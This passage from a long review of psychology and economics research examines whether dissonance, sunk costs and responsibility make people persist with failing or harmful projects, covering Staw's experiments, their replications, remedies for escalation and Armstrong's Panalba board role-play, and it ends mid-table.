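| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

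The students who were free to refuse felt freer, but they changed their views no more than the students under instruction. The results are consistent with an effect of choice no larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both groups that argued for higher fees moved about a point toward supporting them, but the students who wrote about other policies also moved about half a point, so arguing accounts for only about half a point of the change. On average, all three groups still firmly opposed the rise at the end.

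Dissonance may not have caused this half-point shift. The students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students ended up the least favourable to higher fees, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort led to the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. The third group did not have to think up arguments for higher fees, so comparing it with the other two does not show whether self-persuasion or dissonance caused the shift.

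### The dispute over what went wrong

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, both dissonance researchers, objected that the students under instruction had not felt especially constrained, since their average of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, which would have left the comparison without a proper control group. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that Covid precautions gave students something else to blame for their discomfort, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the start made the issue seem less important.

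In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, rather than by what the experimenter had told them. Among students who wrote against their own view, only those who reported high freedom of choice brought their attitudes into line with the essay, as the traditional theory predicts.

In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues answered both commentaries. They collected earlier studies that had measured how free people felt, and in nine of them the "low choice" group had felt even freer than in the replication. The researchers who ran those nine studies still took their results as support for dissonance theory. In the reanalysis, students with strong views on fees may have felt less free to argue the other side and also been harder to persuade, in which case feeling free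 would not have caused any change in attitude.

Another problem with the reanalysis is that reminding students they could refuse raised their sense of freedom by about two points on a nine-point scale. If feeling free makes people change their minds, these students should have changed theirs more than the others did, but they did not. A defender of the theory could reply that people experience full dissonance once their sense of freedom passes some modest level, but Sleegers and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on whether choice works this way.

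They were also reluctant to accept explanations that critics had thought of only after seeing the results. They argued that if a short unrelated task can remove the effect, dissonance would rarely occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something. A third commentary, by Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann, noted that when large projects fail to replicate a finding, the results usually vary little between sites, which makes local conditions a less plausible explanation for the failure.

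The strongest part of the reply is its criticism of the earlier research. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 studies that used essays of this kind and manipulated choice. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and the largest had 70. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology, 0.43 standard deviations, a study needs 86 people per group. With 13.5 people per group, the chance is a little under 20%.

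A study that small generally reaches statistical significance only if it finds a difference of about 0.8 or more. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be large even when the true effect is small or absent. One earlier meta-analysis put the average for this kind of experiment at 0.81. The older findings may still be real, but a hundred small successes are weaker evidence than they appear to be, and the one large study deserves more weight than any of them.

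Sleegers and colleagues do not think they have refuted dissonance theory, because they tested only one of its standard experiments. Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of writing the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis". In *Cognitive Dissonance*, an overview that Vaidis helped to revise, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues likewise conclude that the theory is still viable, though its best-known method may not be.

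There is good evidence that arguing against one's own view is uncomfortable and shifts opinion slightly, but no good evidence that the shift depends on having been free to refuse. For the sealant company, this suggests that a press officer ordered to defend the product may come to believe in it as much as a manager who volunteered. Choosing to write an essay is different from having launched a product, but the result still counts somewhat against self-justification, which predicts that people who feel responsible will change their beliefs more than those who do not.

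### Whether a project will succeed

The tuition-fee replication measured opinions, and its participants had invested nothing. Arkes and Blumer instead tested whether an imagined investment changed a forecast. Participants imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm brought out a faster and more economical one. The 76 students who read this gave the plane an average 41% chance of financial success. Another 82 read about a company that had not yet started and was considering spending its last $1 million on such a plane, and their average estimate was 34%.

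The difference was barely statistically significant, and the two stories differed in more than the sunk cost. As Arkes and Blumer noticed, a $10 million plane may sound like a better product than a $1 million one. They ran another experiment in which the company that had not yet started would spend $10 million, and the students were as unwilling to build the plane as before. But they didn't ask those students how likely the plane was to succeed, so the experiment supports their finding about spending but leaves the one about belief open to doubt.

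Arkes and Hutzel reused the plane scenario in 2000 to test whether the optimism causes the spending. In their first experiment, half of the 148 students read that a marketing department with a very accurate record put the chance of success at 34%.

| | Sunk cost | No sunk cost |
|---|---|---|
| **No figure given** | | |
| Average estimate of success | 38% | 30% |
| Chose to invest | 65% | 19% |
| **Told the chance was 34%** | | |
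| Average estimate of success | 37% | 35% |
| Chose to invest | 70% | 29% |

Giving the figure removed most of the difference in belief, but the difference in spending hardly changed, from 45 percentage points to 41.

Deciding to spend might make people more optimistic, even if optimism is not the main cause of the spending. In the second experiment, 230 students read that they had already put either 10% or 90% of the company's research money into the plane. Half estimated the plane's chance of success before deciding whether to spend the rest, and half decided first. Each student gave one estimate with the remaining money and one without it. Averaged over both questions, the estimates were 50% among students who estimated first and 57% among those who decided first. Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people first decide to continue and then raise their estimate to justify the decision.

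This fits the racetrack results, but many of the students decided not to invest, and someone who has just rejected the plane has no reason to exaggerate its prospects. If justification raises estimates after a decision, they should rise among those who invested and stay level or fall among those who refused. Arkes and Hutzel tested for combined effects like this one and found none that involved the timing of the estimate. Such a difference can be hard to detect with 230 people, but without it the rise is only weak evidence that people were justifying their decisions.

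A larger sunk cost also did not make the students more optimistic about a finished plane. With full funding, those who had already spent 90% of the money gave the plane a 68% chance of success, and those who had spent 10% gave it 69%. The first group was more optimistic only about a plane that never got the rest of the money, which is reasonable because a nearly complete plane is worth more than one barely begun. The groups' spending decisions still differed in the usual direction, with 58% of the first group and 37% of the second choosing to invest.

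Even if people raise their estimates after deciding, they may not believe the higher number. Arkes and Hutzel acknowledged that their students could have been trying to look consistent to whoever read the questionnaire, and that their experiments could not separate this from a real change of mind. In a company, an executive who wanted to look consistent might tell the board that prospects are excellent, while one who believed it might put her own savings into the project.

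If optimism results from the decision, correcting it will do little to change the decision. Arkes and Hutzel give the example of the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal project that Congress debated in 1981. A senator who opposed it pointed out that no coal company had shown interest in using it, although coal was supposed to be one of its main cargoes. The Senate voted to continue anyway. But the project's supporters may have had reasons other than the money already spent, as Arkes and Blumer had noted, and some may have wanted the canal without expecting it to pay for itself.

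### Clinging to an earlier belief

The plane experiments don't account for what people thought of the project before any money went into it. Someone who launches a product usually expects it to do well, and she may keep expecting that because she already believed it, not because she made the decision. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tried to separate these two explanations. They recruited 142 people, about two-thirds MBA students and the rest middle managers, to consider launching an improved valve for controlling truck emissions at a cost of $2.5 million.

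Some participants decided whether to launch the valve, knowing that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. Others gave an anonymous opinion of its prospects while their boss decided, and then supposedly worked on something else for two years. Both groups later learned that the valve had sold much less than expected because of a production fault that nobody could correct. An analyst's report showed that the company would do better to withdraw the valve and sell the equipment. Researchers had earlier given 20 academic experts the financial information from a similar version of the case, and all 20 chose to stop. Of the 130 participants who had favoured the launch or seemed likely to have done so, 68 chose to continue.

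Participants whose earlier view was more favourable interpreted the new sales figures more favourably, whichever group they were in. Participants also tended to give more weight to whatever had improved and less to whatever had got worse. The original report had said that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success and industry growth for only 8%. Market share then turned out badly and growth turned out well, but nothing in the new report suggested that these percentages had changed. A sealant manager would be changing the weights in the same way if she decided, after the laboratory's report, that customer satisfaction was the best measure of a product's safety.

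An earlier belief can reasonably have some influence. Suppose she starts by thinking that the odds are nine to one that the sealant is safe, and that the laboratory's result is six times as likely if the sealant is harmful as if it is safe. The odds should fall to 1.5 to one, a 60% chance that it is safe. But if her confidence leads her to think the result is only twice as likely, the odds fall to 4.5 to one and she still puts the chance at 82%. She has counted her original confidence twice, first as her starting point and then as a reason to doubt the evidence.

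Making the original decision did not noticeably affect how participants updated their beliefs. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that escalation does not require having made that decision, and that its main cause is the persistence of early beliefs. The first conclusion is well supported, since people who had not made the decision also stuck with the valve. But the results do not rule out an effect of responsibility. Before the analysis controlled for beliefs, the odds of continuing were about 2.3 times as high for people who had made the decision, a statistically significant difference. After it did, the odds were still about 2.2 times as high, though the difference was no longer statistically significant. Responsibility may well have made people persist without making them more optimistic, as the sunk cost seems to have done in Arkes and Hutzel's first experiment.

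Participants reported their updated beliefs after choosing whether to continue, so some of their optimism may have been a justification for that choice. Biyalogorsky and colleagues reasoned that if responsibility led people to continue and then to adjust their beliefs, those who had made the original decision should have ended up more optimistic than those who had inherited it, but they did not. This is evidence against responsibility starting the process, but someone who inherited the valve could also have decided to keep it and then looked for reasons. Settling the order would require asking some participants for their updated beliefs before the second decision and others after it.

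Both groups had also recorded a forecast before the launch. An anonymous forecast is still a commitment, though a very small one, and the experiment had no group of newcomers without an earlier opinion. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommended that someone with no prior beliefs about the project decide whether to continue it. On their account, a successor from inside the sealant company who already thinks the product is safe would misread the laboratory's report much as her predecessor did. An official at a regulator who had approved the product might misread it in the same way, even with no financial stake in it.

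Everyone in the valve experiment read the same reports, so they could misjudge the evidence but not avoid it, whereas real managers also decide what to look for. In a series of experiments published in 2012, Thomas Schultze, Felix Pfeiffer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt examined whether people who have had bad news about an investment are biased in how they search for further information, how they weigh it, or both, and whether this leads them to invest more. A better study may eventually convince a manager who weighs evidence badly, but a manager who never orders one may judge her evidence fairly and still have too little of it.

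### From success to danger

The participants in these experiments answered questions about boring tasks, horses, tuition fees, a plane and a valve. None had to estimate a danger to others. People who have sunk money into a plane have a reason to hope that it will sell. But if injuries would neither hurt the business nor trouble her conscience, a sunk cost gives the sealant manager no reason to hope that the vapour is harmless.

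Mistakes about danger are also harder to correct. A bettor learns within minutes that his horse has lost, whereas a manager who underestimates a slow lung disease may retire before anyone can show she was wrong. But a laboratory finding of scarred lungs is firmer evidence than a sales forecast for an imaginary plane, so managers may have less room for wishful thinking.

Research on people who care about animals but eat meat comes closer to the manager's position, because the harm falls on others. Buttlar and colleagues describe a meat-eater who might reduce his discomfort by persuading himself that "ethical meat" does not really harm animals. They consider this a promising way to study dissonance and note that it has already passed a preregistered replication. But unlike the manager, a meat-eater can stop easily and has no money invested in a factory.

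The changes in belief were also small. In Arkes and Blumer's experiment, participants with a sunk cost put the plane's chance of failure at 59%, about a tenth lower than the 66% estimated by those without one. If investing in the sealant lowered its owner's estimate of the harm by the same proportion, the estimate would fall from $50 million to about $45 million. In the earlier example, she counted each dollar of harm to others as 20 cents of her own and stood to gain $5 million by continuing. She would now count the harm as about $9 million instead of $10 million, and would still stop. To continue, she would have to believe that the harm was less than half its true size. Years of work on a real product might distort her judgment that much, but an experiment in which students spend a few minutes imagining a plane cannot test this.

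## Experiments on whether people keep investing in a failing course

Staw's 1976 experiment measured spending rather than beliefs. He asked 240 business students to imagine being a senior financial executive at a company with falling earnings. Half of them read figures on its consumer and industrial products divisions and chose one to get an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half read that someone else had already chosen. All the students then saw results for the next five years. In half of the cases, the division that got the money had recovered while the other kept losing money, and in the rest the results were reversed. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

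The table shows roughly how many millions of dollars, on average, they gave the division that had received the earlier money.

| | That division had done well | That division had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | 9.2 | 13 |
| Someone else had chosen it | 8.4 | 9.4 |

In Staw's experiment, students who had made a failed choice invested almost two-thirds of the new money in it, while those who had inherited the same failed choice split the money nearly evenly. The two groups' average investments in that choice differed by about $3.6 million. When the earlier choice had succeeded, the difference was less than $1 million. Staw attributed the larger difference after a failure to self-justification.

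It is less clear that these students were wasting money. The funds were for research that might revive the company's earnings, and a struggling division may need such research more than a healthy one. Students whose division had recovered had no failure to justify, yet they gave a little over half of the money to the other, weaker division. The experiment shows that responsibility changed how students divided the money, but it does not show that $13 million was too much.

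The students who chose for themselves may also have favoured their division because they already thought it had the better future, not because they wanted to justify their choice. Suppose every student would give $12 million to the division she thinks has the better future, and $8 million to the other. Those who made the choice would all give $12 million to the division they chose. Only about half of those who inherited a choice would agree with it, so as a group they would give that division $10 million on average. The $2 million gap would come entirely from preferences the students had before anyone chose.

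*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes a 2009 study in which Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured such preferences and found that they explained the whole effect of responsibility. However, the simplest form of this explanation predicts the same gap after good news as after bad, whereas Staw found a much larger gap after bad news.

David Sleesman and colleagues pooled the later research in a 2012 meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. It reviewed more than 160 studies, according to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018). The meta-analysis found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time, and support for an effect of responsibility for the initial decision. Confidence, expertise and anticipated regret were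 also associated with escalation, and a threat to the person's ego was among the strongest predictors.

In the meta-analysis, preferences had only a small effect, which Sleesman and colleagues judged too weak to explain the effect of responsibility. They also compared studies in which participants made the first decision with studies in which experimenters only told them they had. If preferences were the cause, people who chose for themselves should have escalated more, but they did not. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that this result is also a problem for self-justification, because people should feel more need to defend a decision they actually made.

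### The pull of money already spent

Arkes and Blumer varied how much the company had already spent, which Staw had kept the same whoever made the decision. In their story about the radar-evading plane, 41 of 48 students (85%) chose to spend the last $1 million of a $10 million budget on finishing the plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) would spend $1 million on starting one.

The sunk cost may not explain all of this large difference, because a nearly finished plane is cheap to complete. At the 41% chance of success that other students gave this plane, spending the last $1 million breaks even if a successful plane brings in $2.4 million. Someone starting from scratch would have to spend $10 million, and at the same odds would need the plane to bring in $24 million. A student who ignored the sunk cost could therefore sensibly finish one plane and refuse to start the other. A cleaner test would use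 a plane that is 90% complete but has cost the participants nothing.

The same ambiguity affects real projects. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed, because nobody would stop the industry once it had "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". This strategy could exploit a bias, but it could also work on rational officials, since finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one.

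Arkes and Blumer also told the story about a company called Acme Airlines, so that the students were judging someone else's decision. When asked whether to finish the plane, 37 of 58 students (64%) said yes, compared with 2 of 37 (5%) when asked whether to start one. Fewer students would finish Acme's plane than their own, which Arkes and Blumer took as some evidence that personal involvement strengthens the effect.

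But students who did not imagine running Acme were also less willing to start the plane. The sunk cost multiplied the odds of investing by about 29 when students imagined running the company and by about 31 when they did not. Imagining themselves as president seems to have made students more willing to invest in the plane whether or not money had already been spent, without increasing the effect of the sunk cost. Self-justification can hardly explain why past spending would sway people who had no part in Acme's decisions.

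In another question, students imagined having bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expecting to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the expensive trip, which Arkes and Blumer present as one of their purest examples of the sunk-cost effect. But when they told other students that they had won the choice of trip in a radio competition, 44 of 86 (51%) chose the expensive one. Students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, even though the question said they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more.

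In an experiment with real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at a university theatre the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who were buying as couples, because two people with different discounts would probably decide together whether to go.

| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
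|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price went more often in the first half of the season, but not significantly more often in the second. Even the first-half difference was statistically significant only because Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. People who had paid $13 went about as often as those who had paid $8, so the size of the sunk cost made little difference. Nothing suggests that the plays were bad, so the experiment shows at most that, for about six months, the price affected how much people used their tickets.

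Sunk costs can also make people spend less. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offered to sell them, for $10,000, a press that ran 50% faster than their current one at about half the cost. Of those who had bought trucks, 77% accepted, compared with 53% of those who had just bought a press. Arkes and Blumer think people want to avoid looking wasteful, and buying a second press would make the first one look like a waste. A sealant company that has just installed a production line might turn down a cheap, safer process for the same reason.

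They doubted that dissonance theory adds much to this explanation. In dissonance experiments, people who have done something unpleasant come to like it better, but investors rarely grow fond of a losing investment. Students who had taken an economics course were no less likely than others to choose the expensive ski trip, but that result means little if people chose the trip for reasons other than the price already paid.

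### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Some early attempts to reproduce the responsibility effect failed. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) ran only the part of Staw's design in which people had made the original choice themselves and it had turned out badly. They found no escalation. People with some personality types cut the failing division's share, and others divided the money about evenly. Without a group that had inherited the decision, they could not test whether responsibility raised the amount, but their participants clearly did not favour the failing division as Staw's had.

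*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports a test with 257 undergraduates in which responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it. This fits the Acme result. It also limits what we can infer about managers from a firm's persistence, because people may keep funding a project whether or not they have a decision to defend.

In 2021, Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers published a close replication in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They gave Staw's story, in Polish, to 425 people recruited through social media, word of mouth and a paid online panel. They removed those who had answered suspiciously fast or slowly, which left 365. These participants gave more money to the division that was doing better, and having made the original choice did not lead them to favour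 a failing division.

The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, with an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 0.26 standard deviations. But the crucial comparison, between people who made a failed choice and people who inherited one, involves only about half of the participants. A difference there would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

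Staw had asked students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues also left out this step, because Staw's hypothesis does not mention it and because writing about a choice makes the details easier to remember. But people who have defended a decision in writing may feel more bound by it, so the omission could have weakened the effect. If it did, responsibility alone is not enough, and the effect depends on having argued for the decision, which most executives who launch a product have done many times.

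FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replications. Its entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists the failed replication by Białek and colleagues and a 2022 study by Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt. FORRT classes the outcome of the 2022 study as mixed. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked whether passing responsibility to someone else reduces escalation. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence of stability over time.

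The atlas doesn't include every study that reused Staw's idea. Białek and colleagues mention one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that did not find it in a marketing task, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports a preregistered replication that partly supported Staw's 1976 results. This makes those results harder to dismiss as a fluke, but a full replication would have been stronger evidence for a theory that so many later researchers take for granted.

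Economists have also tried to reproduce the effect with their own methods, which normally involve paying participants according to their decisions and not deceiving them. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) varied who had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. People reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a loss.

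This suggests that while the hazardous product was still making money, the sealant manager would feel little of the pressure Staw described.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how participants understood the task, though the studies also differ in several other ways. Staw's students tended to see research money as a way to help weak divisions, so they could give more to a failing choice without feeling foolish, which left room for self-justification. Białek and colleagues' participants saw it as a bet on strong divisions, so giving more to a failing choice would have meant openly backing a weak one.

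| Study | What was at stake | How people became responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | Imaginary money | Chose a division and wrote a justification | Gave most to their own failed choice |
| Singer and Singer | Staw's task | Everyone was responsible | No escalation |
| Białek and colleagues | Imaginary money | Chose a division, with no written justification | No escalation |
| Martens and Orzen | An investment in an economics experiment | Made the first investment | Reacted differently to bad news linked to a loss |

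Nobody has shown which of these differences matters. An experiment could test them by randomly varying whether people write a justification and whether they are told that research money works best in weak divisions or in strong ones. The safest conclusion for now is that responsibility makes people persist in some circumstances, but less reliably than its prominence in management textbooks suggests.

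### When real money is at stake

Most of these experiments used imaginary money, and people may behave differently with their own. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories. In a task that measured their behaviour, the same participants showed the opposite effect and were less inclined to continue after they had spent more.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes an earlier attempt to test responsibility with real rewards, a 1998 experiment by Kirby and Davis in which people ran a "company" that solved anagrams by a set strategy. Those who had chosen the strategy invested more in continuing with it after it failed. But this experiment also had problems. Everyone received the same discouraging feedback however well they had done, and although participants were told that their profits bought raffle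 tickets, everyone got the same number.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports three experiments with a fairer task, based on poker. In the first, 51 people each played 100 rounds against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. In each round, a player could bet points to reveal another card or quit and keep the remaining points. The first bet was 10 points, and the amount doubled each time, to 160 for the fifth. In half of the rounds, the computer had already placed some of the bets. Players were more likely to keep betting when they had placed the earlier bets themselves.

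People bet on hands they like, so the rounds in which players placed the initial bet themselves might have been more promising. The analysis controlled for the actual chance of losing. In the second and third experiments, players also indicated whether they preferred the initial investment, and responsibility still made a difference. Players even persisted more with their own bets than with bets that an algorithm had placed according to the best available odds. This is the clearest evidence so far that responsibility has an effect beyond preferences.

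The experiment does not quite support Staw's explanation, because responsible players were more persistent in general, not just when things were going badly. They stayed too long with bad hands, while players who took over the computer's bets tended to give up too early on good ones. People who feel attached to their own decisions would behave this way even when nothing had gone wrong. The same attachment might lead a firm to keep selling a good product through a difficult first year, but also to keep selling a dangerous one.

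In the third experiment, players persisted more when the game described outcomes as losses rather than gains, as prospect theory predicts. In an earlier study with imaginary money and groups of three, Rutledge (1995) found that responsibility also mattered more when results were described as losses.

### Responding to further bad news

Observing only one decision after one piece of bad news can give a misleading impression of how long people persist. Jackson and colleagues had 110 students make up to five decisions about a radar-evading plane, with more bad news before each one. Their model estimated that about 98% were willing to continue after the initial investment. By the last decision, the estimate had fallen to 68%, and those who continued were also less willing to put money in.

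Earlier studies had conflicting results on this pattern. In one, participants increased their investment after the first bad news, cut it after the second and raised it again after the third. In another, participants made ten decisions, and they escalated at first and then steadily withdrew.

The students' confidence in their decisions also fell as they continued, and they became angrier. Less confident students were more likely to abandon the project at the next decision. If justifying a decision restored people's peace of mind, confidence should have held up, at least among those who stayed. The experiment had no group with good news or without a sunk cost, so we cannot tell how much of the persistence was due to past spending. Another limitation is that the students gained nothing by deciding well. Still, the results suggest that people can keep going without having persuaded themselves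 that all is well.

Jackson and colleagues gave students bad news without offering them a choice, but Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt's 2012 experiments also let people choose what to read. An earlier study had suggested that people responsible for a failure look for information that supports their decision. Schultze and colleagues repeated that study with many more participants, then improved the method, and found no such bias. People who had made the failed decision looked for much the same information as people who had not.

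In the third and fourth experiments, people responsible for the failure judged the information they had found to be more favourable to further investment, which partly explained why they invested more. This is some of the best evidence that responsibility can affect judgement as well as spending. It conflicts with the valve experiment by Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, in which people who had inherited the decision misread the new figures as much as those who had made it. One possible reason is that even those who inherited the decision had their own earlier forecast to protect.

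If the finding on search carries over to companies, the sealant managers might carefully read the laboratory's report and any others they could find, rather than avoid them, and come away more reassured than an outsider would. Unlike participants in an experiment, though, the managers could face legal consequences for reading a report, since a lawyer might later ask who had read it.

### Why observers trust people who persist

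Concern for their reputation could also lead people to persist. In the Kanodia model, the people judging a manager do not know that his project has failed. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) examined what happens when observers know about the failure.

In the first of three experiments, 429 Americans read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. Those who read that she finished it anyway rated her higher for integrity and benevolence than those who read that she stopped, but only slightly higher for ability. They also thought she was funnier, though nothing in the story was about her sense of humour, so some of the effect may come from a general tendency to see people who persist more favourably.

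The second experiment tested whether these impressions affected how much money people would entrust to a partner. Another 602 people heard that a partner had read the same scenario and decided either to finish the product or to drop it. Each could then send any part of a small bonus to the partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of their money to partners who had escalated and 47% to partners who had stopped, which Dorison and colleagues report as 29% more. The partner was fictitious and the experimenters assigned the decision at random, so the difference came from the decision itself.

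A manager who abandons a failing product may therefore lose standing with others, even when everyone can see that it was failing. Persistence protects a reputation for competence in the Kanodia model, but in these experiments it mainly earned a reputation for loyalty. A board might think a chief executive is wrong about a product and still value her loyalty to it. However, the experiments did not cover cases in which anyone was hurt, and people who admire someone for finishing a mediocre plane may not admire her for continuing to sell a sealant that scars lungs.

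The third experiment tested whether people persist in order to earn this trust. Dorison and colleagues asked participants to make the decision themselves, and told some of them that a person who might send them money would see it. Of 2,787 people, 1,589 remained after checks that they had understood the task. The odds of escalating were about 5% higher among those told their decision would be seen, a difference well within what chance would produce. Those who escalated were slightly more trustworthy, returning 35% of the money compared with 31% for those who stopped.

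Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have absorbed how others would judge them, and so act the same way when nobody is watching. This is possible, but people would also act the same way if they did not know that persistence earns trust, or did not care. The experiments show that people can gain from escalating, but not that they escalate for this reason, at least when the gain is a few cents from a stranger. Reputation matters much more to a chief executive whose job depends on it.

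### What makes people stop

If people persist because they fear being blamed for a bad outcome, judging them differently might help. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw reported that people escalated less when they expected others to judge how well they had made the decision instead of how it turned out. A manager judged this way could abandon a project without admitting that she had managed it badly, as long as she had made the original decision carefully.

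The idea has not held up well. FORRT's entry for *Deescalation strategies* records a failed replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They kept their first experiment as close as possible to the original and did not find the effect. They then strengthened the difference between the two kinds of accountability and still did not reproduce the original result. A company that relied on this kind of evaluation to make its managers face bad news would have little evidence that it works.

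Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives, who are more like the people running companies than students are. Without a remedy, the executives showed a strong tendency to stay with a new product that had failed. Neither better information nor having the executives set their own rule at launch for when to withdraw the product reduced this tendency much. The most effective remedies were committing them beforehand to a rule set for them, or having someone new decide whether to continue.

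Self-set rules may have failed because an executive who writes her own rule feels free to rewrite it, or sets a lenient one because she expects the product to succeed. This is a reason for someone outside the sealant company's launch team to decide beforehand how many injuries would lead to a withdrawal. But a count of injuries is harder to check than a sales target, because managers who could not dispute the rule might still argue that a particular customer's illness had some other cause.

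Several theories predict that a new decision maker will succeed, so that success does not show why the original one persisted. The reason hardly matters to a company that only wants to stop wasting money, since bringing in a new decision maker may work whichever theory is right.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is more qualified. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested in a working organisation whether it helps to have different people make the first and later decisions. They found only conditional support. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's mixed results are another reason for caution.

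A simpler remedy is to plan when to stop and think. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, asked people to form an if-then plan that called for careful deliberation, not quitting, at a critical point in the task. In three experiments, one with a standard escalation task and two with the poker-based task, those with the plan were less likely to stick with a failing course. The plan seems to have made them pay more attention to new information, which would also help them continue when the news was good.

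A manager's past mistakes, as well as her part in the current product, may affect whether she keeps investing in it. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a project that failed affected later escalation differently from having abandoned one that would have succeeded. This is another reason why results from students with no such history may not apply to experienced executives.

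In *Getting Out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), Emilio Barkett, Olivia Long and Paul Kröger gave language models a two-stage investment task like Staw's. Across 6,500 trials, models escalated very little when they decided alone, but escalation appeared when several deliberated as a group. The result for single models is not very surprising, because a language model has no career to protect and its training text probably includes plenty of advice about ignoring sunk costs. The models in a group may have escalated because they tended to agree with one another, which could happen without any attachment to past spending.

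## Experiments in which the harm falls on other people

In Staw's experiment, the worst a participant could do was waste a company's money. Armstrong, in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), studied a decision that would earn a company money and kill some of its customers. He had groups of seven play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, as it decided in 1969 what to do about its antibiotic Panalba. Upjohn had sold Panalba, though Armstrong invented some details of the case. Almost 2,000 students and managers in ten countries took part, in courses that presented the case as an exercise in decision-making.

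The players read that Panalba brought in $18 million a year, about 12% of Upjohn's American income. Medical scientists estimated that it also caused 14 to 22 deaths a year that patients would have avoided by taking a competitor's drug, which worked as well and cost about the same. A panel of impartial scientists had unanimously recommended a ban, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to impose one. Each board had 45 minutes to choose one of five responses. Armstrong estimated the cost of each response in millions of dollars, and gave some boards all of these figures and others only the stockholders' losses.

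| | Stockholders | Customers | Employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the drug immediately | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop production but sell existing stock | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
| Stop promotion but supply doctors who ask | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
| Keep selling until the ban | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Keep selling and fight the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

Fighting the ban saves stockholders $16 million compared with a recall, but costs customers $33.8 million in uncompensated deaths and illnesses. Panalba is therefore a profitable hazard, like the sealant, rather than a losing investment.

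None of the 57 boards in the control condition recalled the drug, and 79% chose to fight the ban. Armstrong also described the case to 71 faculty members, students and managers who took no part in the role-play, and told them that Upjohn had fought the ban. Of these, 97% called the decision socially irresponsible, and only 2% said they would have made it themselves.

This contrast is striking, but the two groups differed in several ways. The outsiders answered alone, and a question about social responsibility made it obvious which answer would look good. The players argued in a group, and most did not realise that the exercise was about responsibility. Of the 32 players Armstrong asked afterwards, 90% could not guess that it was.

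### Changing the board's job

Armstrong then varied what the players were told about the board's purpose. Some read that their board had resolved years earlier to represent the stockholders. Others read that it had resolved to consider everyone with a stake in the company, including customers and employees, and they received the full table of losses. In a third version, players also received the full table, but representatives of consumers, employees, suppliers and the public replaced four of the company's seven directors.

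| Board | Number of boards | Fought the ban | Chose something in between | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
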